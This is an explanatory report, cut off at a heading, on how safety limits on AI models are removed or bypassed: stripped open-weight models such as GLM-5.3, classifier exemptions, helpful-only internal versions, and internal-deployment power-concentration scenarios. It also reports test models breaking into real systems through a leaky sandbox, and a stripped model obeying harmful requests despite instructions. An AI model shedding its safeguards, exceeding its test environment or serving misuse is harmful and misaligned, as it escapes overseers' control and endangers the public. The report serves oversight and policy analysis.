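# Removal of Safety Limits from AI Models by Private Parties, and the Risk of Weapons-Relevant Use

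## What are an AI model's safety limits, and who can change them?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a program that answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. The companies that offer such models restrict what the models will help with. For example, a chatbot that explains how a vaccine works will normally decline to explain how to turn a virus into a weapon. The term "safety limits" covers everything that keeps a model from helping with dangerous requests, including refusals learned in training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and checks on customers.

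Private parties control nearly all of these limits. Whoever runs a model can usually loosen or remove them, often for ordinary reasons such as testing or medical research, and in many cases nobody outside has to know. This report covers what could follow if a private company, small group or individual removes the limits without disclosing it and uses the model for weapons work that states used to do.

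The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), along with the tools of cyberattack. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The four CBRN kinds are grouped together because they could cause mass harm.

### How a model gets its knowledge and its refusals

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights because each one sets the strength of a connection in a network loosely inspired by the brain. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

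An algorithm sets a model's weights during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes the main stage, called pre-training. The developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, and the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a broad stock of information, much of it scientific, and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

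A second, much cheaper round of training, which includes safety training, turns the base model into a usable assistant. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes the usual techniques. Developers write example requests with the answers they want, including refusals of requests for weapons instructions, and train the model to imitate those answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, or have another AI system compare them against written principles, and reward the model for the kind of answer that is preferred. Then they collect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals, and train the model to resist those too, though attackers keep finding new ones.

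The Forum writes that safety training modifies "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities", and that further training can undo it. This admission carries some weight because the Forum's members rely on the technique, but it is probably a little too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on how developers test and train models for safety, reports evidence consistent with the view that this late-stage training shifts refusals more readily than knowledge, in selected models and settings. The evidence does not establish that the training changes only style, and safety training sometimes changes a model's scores on reasoning tests as well. It is safer to say that safety training mainly changes which requests a model refuses and leaves most of its capabilities in place.

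### The limits outside the model

Because some jailbreaks succeed, developers add more layers of protection around the models they keep on their own computers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes three layers for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers, and detection of misuse after it happens.

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes one. Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted biology from blocked biology, generates training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. The developer can change what the classifier blocks within weeks. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026,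 the rules were so broad that the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and the number of biology requests diverted in its tests fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

Some classifiers monitor a model's internal computation as well as its text. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a 2026 news report on three OpenAI models, a fast classifier scans every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attack. In two of the three models, a second classifier monitors the internal computation and can pause an answer partway through while another model determines whether to release it.

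Account monitoring looks for dangerous projects that may seem alarming only when many conversations are viewed together, so a company has to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that traffic be stored for 30 days. At OpenAI, a suspicious exchange can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations and sometimes a review by a person, who may recommend a ban.

Developers use customer checks to control who can access their services. They can block users in countries under sanctions or ask for proof of identity, and they require an application for more sensitive services. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organizations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. Terms of use forbid weapons work on all these services. The terms alone don't prevent misuse, but they give the company grounds to cut a customer off.

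### What a model can do and what it will do

This report distinguishes between a model's capability and its willingness. Capability means the tasks a model can perform and how well it performs them. Willingness means how readily it complies with requests, and implies nothing about whether it has wishes or feelings. Removing a safety limit exposes knowledge the model already had, without adding any.

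In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run critical infrastructure. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though the tests included no attempts to evade them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

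The arrangement continued with the November 2026 versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes any gap between the two versions' scores to tasks where the public version's safeguards step in. On one test of scientific research, the gap was tiny, 74.6% against 75.3%. Limits of this kind evidently affect ordinary users little, and removing them adds little outside the areas they guard. But the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in the filters around the model, so comparing them cannot show how deeply safety training itself shapes the model.

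Developers can try to limit a model's dangerous capabilities directly, by leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data or by making a finished model unlearn it. If that works, removing the safety limits exposes less dangerous capability. But someone who holds the weights can train the model further on specialised material and add capabilities it lacked on release.

### Uplift

Capability in turn matters only in comparison with what a person could have done without the model. This difference, called uplift, is how much better someone does with a model than with only the internet and other ordinary sources. Suppose 200 people who have never repaired a washing machine each get one with the same fault, an afternoon to fix it and an internet connection, and half of them also get an AI model. If 30 of the 100 people without the model succeed and 45 of the 100 with it do, the uplift is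 15 percentage points. If 30 succeed in each group, the uplift is zero, even if the model discusses the repair fluently.

The size of the figure depends on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, which did not all use the same one. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these are useful because the total can keep growing even when each new model looks like a small step from those already on the market.

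How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. In the policies METR compared, Anthropic had one threshold for a model that significantly helps people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use CBRN weapons, and another for a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts. A model might help the first group a great deal and the second not at all, or the reverse.

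### Who can change the limits

A controller is anyone who can change how a model runs. How much they can change depends most on whether they have the model's weights. Customers can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, which keeps the weights on its own machines. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

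| Controller | Limits it can switch off | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All of them | Its own staff; outsiders only if someone tells them |
| Licensed host of a closed model | None under the developer's terms | The developer, if its monitoring is working |
| Host of an open-weight model | All of them | The host, and customers who notice that the refusals have gone |
| Customer with special terms | None directly; the developer lifts certain ones on request | The developer's automated monitoring; under some terms the warnings go to the customer's own staff |
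| Downloader of an open-weight model | All of them | Nobody, unless the downloader publishes the result |
| Thief with a full copy of the weights | All of them | The developer may notice the theft; nobody need see the later use |
| Insider at the developer or host | Whatever the insider's access allows | Colleagues and security staff, if they are looking |

The developer has the most control over these limits, since it holds the weights, builds the classifiers and reads the logs. It can also keep a helpful-only model, a version it never trained to refuse, for use inside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

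A hosting company's control over safety limits depends on which models it hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, and Anthropic applied its 30-day storage rule to those services as well as its own. It is less clear how far a host's engineers could get around such terms if they tried. A host that runs an open-weight model is under no such supervision and can add filters or leave them out.

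Developers lift some of the limits for customers with special terms, for a stated purpose. When Anthropic announced its biology programme, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers and keep the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the company still blocks content associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse.

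Some customers also negotiate who monitors their use of a model. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to a supplier storing their confidential traffic, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered them a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or cyber capabilities, and send warnings to the customer. The process does not require review by Anthropic staff. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

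This design seems sensible against a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the firm knows its own people and has good reason to act. It helps much less if the firm's leaders are misusing the model, because they then receive the warnings about themselves. The classifiers still block what they blocked before, so only detection is weaker. In November 2026 the new system was not yet available for Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers in its cybersecurity programme keep their existing agreements to store no data.

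The developer of an open-weight model can no longer enforce nearly any of the safety limits outside the weights. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial for a downloader to disable, and no developer can centrally monitor copies that run on other people's machines. The developer also can't recall the model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it restored the earlier version. It can't do that for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The trained refusals are included in the download, but a downloader can remove them too, and many people have published these altered copies, known as stripped models.

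Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it, small organizations adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patient data to anyone. That privacy also hides misuse. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could alter the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. Eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had committed in writing to protecting their weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. An insider whose job includes permission to run the model without its filters may not need to steal the weights.

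A rival can also copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on a large number of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude and has built a classifier to detect them, partly because the resulting model's owners could release it without adequate safeguards.

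## What happens when the limits are taken off a downloadable model?

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, account monitoring or customer checks. No one can revoke access to the copy afterwards (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review).

A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but these are a shallow layer of behavior over a large body of knowledge. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a comparatively small change and leave the knowledge nearly intact.

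In September 2026, Anthropic reported the cost of removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. GLM-5.3 had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic's researchers removed its refusals as part of a study, it refused between 2% and 12%. According to *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post on the findings (Vonk, 2026), the work cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The researchers' work used some 2,200 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour). Pre-training a large model might occupy 10,000 chips for four weeks, or 6.7 million chip-hours, about 3,000 times as much.

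The model's safeguards were weak even without that alteration. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that simple techniques defeated them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, with the 100% figure coming from the altered weights. The same attacks failed against Claude, but two of the three techniques need a degree of control over the model that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so for those two the comparison reflects a difference in access.

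Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk rightly points out that the warning also serves Anthropic's interests. But other people had already removed the model's limits. Altered copies appeared online within days of its release, and at least one company was selling access to one before Anthropic published anything.

### How many stripped models there are, and who wants them

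Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, listed more than 6,000 models with their safety limits removed in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. The count covers only models altered by one popular method, so the full total is higher. But people often post several versions of the same model, and the listings don't show how many people run these models or what they use them for.

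New software has made removing a model's safety limits much easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, and a $400 laptop can handle only small models. Still, a tenfold rise in listings is about what one would expect if he is broadly right.

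Most of the evidence about how people use models with their limits removed is anecdotal. Several users of the social network X said they had generated pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Michigan Public does not indicate that anyone confirmed this claim. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI received a recommendation for software that removes the limits.

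Removing the limits also has legitimate uses. People who test computer networks for weaknesses need a model that will attack those networks. Police may want to simulate a terrorist plot, and a company building a classifier to catch harmful messages needs examples to train it on. Safety researchers remove models' limits to find out what the models could do in the worst case, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

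In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial services, but Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this did not work. They had to submit large volumes of material from a real attack, which can look very much like preparation for one. Boudier advises other security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines beforehand. That is a good argument for private copies and for models that refuse less, but a weaker one for stripped models, because an ordinary open-weight model may well be enough.

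### A stripped model for sale

Since 31 August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto, California, has sold access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety limits removed. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and, by its own account, held back the weights for two more weeks to finish its safety work, so the altered version was on sale within days of the weights becoming public. Customers need no special hardware because the startup runs the model on its own service.

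The model still has some limits. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the model will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. The article mentions no equivalent limit on text about weapons. The company advertises the model for the "offensive cyber" work and security testing that other models decline.

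On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the startup says that ordinary refusals block legitimate work. It lists its intended customers as security testers, content-moderation teams, machine-learning researchers, producers of training data, and defence and government contractors. Customers can write their own rules for when the service allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates a request. The service sends a record of each decision to a system the customer chooses, and the startup retains no traffic by default.

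Rules of this kind could help a bank or hospital control its employees. They do little to stop a customer whose leaders intend harm, because those leaders write the rules and keep the logs. Anthropic's arrangement for customers who keep their own records has a similar weakness, but the developer's classifiers still block dangerous requests, whatever the customer wants.

Wright sees a market among developers who find mainstream models too quick to refuse, and recalls the complaints about Fable 5. But he calls it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the product a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies offering jailbroken versions of the same models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous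 capabilities without any regulation.

McGuire's objection has force, but a hosted service is in one respect easier to restrict than a download, because it has an address, an owner and presumably payment records that a government could start from. However, it also opens the model to people who could not have run it themselves.

### What stripped models agree to do

The most direct comparison of stripped and ordinary models on questions about terrorism comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology. In a pilot test published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. The testers asked each question once, without following up or retrying after a refusal. They varied whether the question stated a harmful purpose,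 a benign one, or none.

The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. When the stated purpose changed from harmful to benign but the technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

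Third parties had removed the safety limits from two of the 27 models and posted them for download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Among models that still had their limits, Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Safety therefore did not split neatly between open and closed models. An open-weight model can evidently ship with good refusals, but its developer cannot guarantee that they will stay in place even a week after release.

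The two high compliance figures are of limited value because they measure only willingness to answer, which is naturally high in a model with no refusals. A stripped model that knows little chemistry can answer every chemistry question without giving any useful help. Two models are also a small sample, and with an average of about 90 responses per model, each figure is rough.

The testers also tried to measure helpfulness by comparing the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches, and judged that about a third gave real assistance beyond that. But only trials in which people attempt the work can show whether better answers lead to better results. Tech Against Terrorism has a stake in the problem looking serious, since it uses the pilot to argue for more benchmarks of this kind, built by specialists like its own. It also argues that developers should try removing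 a model's refusals before publishing it. Still, its figures on whether removal works fit Anthropic's finding that a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safety limits refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests, though the two sets of questions differed.

Compliance rates also don't measure how a model stripped of its limits answers. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some of these models respond to a violent plan with cheerful encouragement. Hunter worries about isolated people, for whom approval might matter more than any technical detail.

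### What removal costs in quality

There is little sign that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 damaged the model's other abilities. Such damage would have offered some protection. Anthropic found no drop on science questions after the removal, and the Palo Alto startup says its version keeps the original's full reasoning and coding ability. Both have an interest in reporting this, since it strengthens Anthropic's warning about a competitor and helps the startup sell its product.

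Some other models perform measurably worse after their limits are removed, and some behave differently in ways unrelated to refusing. The loss in performance seems to depend on the model and on how carefully someone does the work.

Short science questions may also be too easy a test. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. The model then finishes the project about 61% of the time. If removing the limits lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, a drop that a test of single questions could easily miss, it finishes only about 36% of the time. A mistake is less likely to ruin a real project, because people and models can notice and correct it. Even so, an unchanged score on a question-and-answer test doesn't establish how well a model would manage long work after its limits are removed.

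### Whether size protects a model

Larger models generally contain more knowledge, so removing their refusals exposes more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this for the research organisation FAR.AI in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, using five versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

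The researchers took two measurements. Accuracy, *a*, was the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a model answered correctly. Compliance, *c*, was the share of dangerous biology requests that it agreed to answer. They multiplied the two to get what they call effective dangerous capability:

*E* = *a* × *c*

The safety gap is the difference in *E* between the stripped model and the original. Accuracy rose with model size, compliance rose sharply after the refusals were removed, and the gap was wider in larger models.

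Part of that widening follows from the arithmetic. If removal leaves accuracy (*a*) unchanged and raises compliance from 10% to 90%, the gap is 0.8 × *a*. A small model with 40% accuracy would have a gap of 0.32, and a large one with 80% accuracy a gap of 0.64, even though removal raised their compliance equally. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The same loss of refusals therefore matters more when the model knows more, and the result does not show that refusals are weaker in large models.

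The measure has other weaknesses. A model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25% of the answers right, so even a stripped model that knows nothing scores above zero. The researchers made the dangerous requests by rewording some of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, but compliance measures only whether a model answers them, not whether its answers are correct. A model that picks the right option from a list may still get the answer wrong when it has to write one out. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that their question sets were small and that they tried only two ways of removing the limits. The general pattern is still believable, since a model that knows more biology would probably have more to reveal.

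Large models are hard to run at home because a model has to fit in a computer's working memory to run at a useful speed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes, while a good home computer has perhaps 64. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware. The models that a person can strip of their limits and run on a cheap laptop are therefore those with the fewest harmful capabilities to expose.

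A large model's size keeps out a person with a home computer and no money to spend, but it is hardly an obstacle for a company, because anyone can rent a data centre by the hour. Vonk describes the remaining barrier as a rental bill, and the bill can be small. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 took eight hours to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. So far, size does not seem to make refusals harder to remove either, since researchers have removed them from a model with a trillion parameters. And once a hosting company offers a large stripped model as a service, as the Palo Alto startup does, only that company has to arrange the hardware.

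The risk from removing a model's limits also depends on how capable open models are. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If the lag stays in this range, a developer that keeps limits on its best closed model gives defenders less than a year before a comparable model is available without them, at least for hacking. The lag could be longer or shorter in biology or chemistry.

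### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can change its mind about releasing a model's weights only until it publishes them. Z.ai seems to have understood this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and delayed the public release by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Anthropic's results suggest that the delay made little lasting difference to anyone determined to remove the refusals.

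Every download is a complete and independent copy. The model can run without an internet connection, and the developer cannot disable it remotely. Removing the original file stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. Releasing a safer version later does not replace those copies either. The terms of use still apply, but they mainly restrain people who are already willing to follow them.

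The developer of a closed model can keep repairing its limits after release, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Meanwhile, removal methods keep improving, and other people can train the model further. A test that finds a model safe to publish in August may therefore be out of date by December. Some researchers are trying to build refusals that survive tampering, but none of the models discussed here had such refusals.

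Hosting sites could take down the stripped models they list. This would probably deter casual users, who take whatever is easiest to find. It would do less to stop people who had already saved copies or could make their own. The developer of one popular removal program told NPR of plans to keep it available if the sites acted, arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful.

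The developer also cannot see how people use the model after downloading it. It may know how many times the file was downloaded from a given site, but not who runs the model, whether they have altered it, or what they ask it. A company that hosts a model with its limits removed could review its customers' traffic if it chose to keep records of it. When someone runs the model on their own machines, others may have no record of its use.

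Once a downloadable model's limits are removed, investigators have to work backwards from a seized computer, an arrest or a boast on a forum. Tech Against Terrorism has logged more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used an AI system as an assistant. These involved at least 11 different AI products, so the total doesn't specifically measure the use of models with their limits removed. Cases revealed by prosecutions also reflect what people were doing months or years earlier.

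## Can a company drop the limits on its own model without outsiders knowing?

A developer can run its own model without safety limits, and people outside the company would usually learn of it only if someone inside told them. The developer can keep a copy from before safety training or train the finished model to refuse less. Its engineers can also turn off the safety classifiers for some users and leave them running for everyone else.

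Developers routinely lift the limits on their own models, mostly for good reasons. They do it to test models, build better filters, and serve customers whose work the filters would block, and they disclose many of these exceptions. But Anthropic also mistakenly left its biology filters off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. If a developer can overlook an exception that large in its own systems, outsiders are unlikely to spot a deliberate one.

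### Versions made to refuse less

Anthropic makes a helpful-only version of each production model when it tests that model. According to the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from all its models, a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons reveals little if the model refuses to take part. Testers therefore use the helpful-only version to estimate what someone could get from the model by stealing it or using a very effective jailbreak. Staff also use it to write training data for classifiers and to simulate users with dangerous knowledge in automated safety tests.

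Anthropic can remove a model's safety limits with only light extra training. One such version that the company tested almost never refused requests, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods and the handling of model weights. It usually complied even when its standing instructions told it to refuse, so a written rule would not have restored the limits. It was also much more lenient when grading other models that had cooperated with harmful requests.

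Anthropic says it does not generally use the helpful-only versions of its models for coding or ordinary advice, but this is a habit, which is weaker than a technical barrier. The company's description of these versions lists their purposes but not the number of employees who can run them. Anthropic had automated systems that screened for misuse such as bioweapons development, but in February they did not cover all internal traffic.

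Other leading developers keep similar versions for staff and testing, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by attacksurfaceai on how AI companies protect their internal models. Some internal models may be more dangerous than a helpful-only one, because researchers sometimes train a model further on specialised material, such as biological data, to find out the most that a misuser could get from it. The essay warns that some internal versions may never go through a full evaluation, because nobody plans to release them.

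### Exemptions the developers disclose

Some customers get a model with fewer limits under arrangements the developer has approved and made public. In February, Anthropic reported that a major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry. A few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic vetted these cases by hand and removed some details of the process from the public report for safety reasons.

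The largest exemption was for the US government. Claude Gov is a family of models that Anthropic trains to refuse less in national security work. The models run on isolated government networks, where Anthropic does not require classifiers. Users need a security clearance, which millions of people hold. Anthropic was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and it did not monitor what they did.

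In Anthropic's tests, the Claude Gov version of its Sonnet 4.5 model cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than the ordinary version. In some cases, it cooperated where Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. Anthropic could not see how the model was used. The government may well watch its own networks closely, but nobody outside it can check.

In spring 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders of computer networks two models that were more permissive than its standard ones, GPT-5.4 Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Attacksurfaceai. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at hacking. Anthropic provides models with reduced cyber safeguards to some early customers and to outside organisations that test hacking ability, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

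Vetting matters a good deal. In the system card for Mythos 5, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Disclosure lets outsiders debate whether a life sciences company should have 10,000 exemptions, but it doesn't show what the people with those exemptions are doing.

### The case for worrying about internal use

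Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a report on internal deployment in 2025. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will first run inside the companies that build them, where hardly anyone else can assess the risk.

A company can use a model internally at any stage of its safety work, including before it has added any limits. Customers and reputation give the company strong reasons to make a public product safe, but these reasons are weaker for a tool that only staff use. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, so a company in a hurry may prefer to skip some of them.

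A company might let all its staff use the model, perhaps including contractors, or only certain teams or a few leaders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who could notice misuse and object. Stix and colleagues point out that a model available only to a chief executive and a few others would have little meaningful oversight, especially if those people had signed strict confidentiality agreements.

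From there the argument turns to power. Suppose a company uses its model to do AI research, and the resulting better model does more of the research. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that improved algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and imagine that AI researchers raise the yearly gain to nine times. The time *t*, in years, that the company then needs for one ordinary year of progress is given by

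9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, so *t* = ½

The company makes progress twice as fast as before. Because the gains come from software, it does not need to build new data centres, which are among the few signs of progress that outsiders can see.

An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the model could use it for their own ends. Abuse inside a company normally requires many people to cooperate, and some of them leave written evidence or refuse. AI workers could replace most of those people. Stix and colleagues write that a company might gain capabilities such as advanced cyberweapons this way, without the checks that apply to an elected government. They also consider a coup possible.

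Much of this is hypothetical, and the report acknowledges that there is little public evidence on internal practice. It also sets aside most kinds of deliberate misuse, including by a rogue employee. For weapons work, however, the first two parts of the argument are enough. A group that wants help with a weapon needs a model that is already good enough, permission to run it without limits, and nobody watching who would object, but it doesn't need an explosive rise in AI ability.

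### What has changed since 2025

At least one company has already kept its best model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August risk assessment, reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had once solved, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two, the speed-up in Apollo's example.

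Anthropic now reviews models before staff use them widely. For Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking ability, it introduced a 24-hour review before broader internal use as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored use inside the company. For Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls. Thezvi welcomes the review but says it was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff.

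These reviews cover the risk that the model will deceive or sabotage the company, but not the risk discussed in this section, which is that the people in charge of the company will misuse an obedient model.

Outside scrutiny has also grown slightly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report, which covered the automation of research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can now demand an outside review of the whole report. The Trust had not done so for the August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

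Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic because the company chose to publish it. The Next Web found no rival that had made a comparable disclosure about its own safeguards. It would be wrong to conclude from this that Anthropic is the most careless developer or that the others have had no such failures.

### Limits that were off without anyone outside knowing

The clearest example began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers for training data. The classifiers did not run on any of these conversations until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

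A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the recording of suspicious exchanges, so reviewers received no warnings. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even a person with modest resources who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

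Anthropic later had one of its models review everything the contractors and other users had typed into the system. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from contractors assigned to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the assigned conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a peaceful or a harmful purpose.

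This is fairly reassuring about what the contractors did. But Anthropic could check only because the raw transcripts still existed, and someone who turned off the limits on purpose could delete them. It is more troubling that the mistake lasted so long and went entirely unmentioned in the published record. In its February report, Anthropic counted thousands of approved exemptions but left out some 50,000 contractors who were working without the filters, because it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The public learned of the gap in August 2026, fifteen months after it opened. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", and it expects there may be similar problems it doesn't know about.

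A second set of failures involved models deliberately run without cyber safeguards. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. An outside evaluator's test environment should have been sealed off, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem prompted it to check its records. It admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests were over.

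In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, were the only ones. Members of Congress also asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The missing limit led to no known weapons work, but the people responsible for the models again learned late what the models had been doing.

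A developer can also change a model's behaviour with a sentence of text. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before whatever the user types. Early in 2025, the press reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at one point instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Stix and colleagues note that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. The instruction concerned politics, not weapons, but it shows that a quiet change can be very small. It came to light in a product that the public was using, whereas an internal model would have no public users who might notice such an instruction.

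### Insiders and thieves

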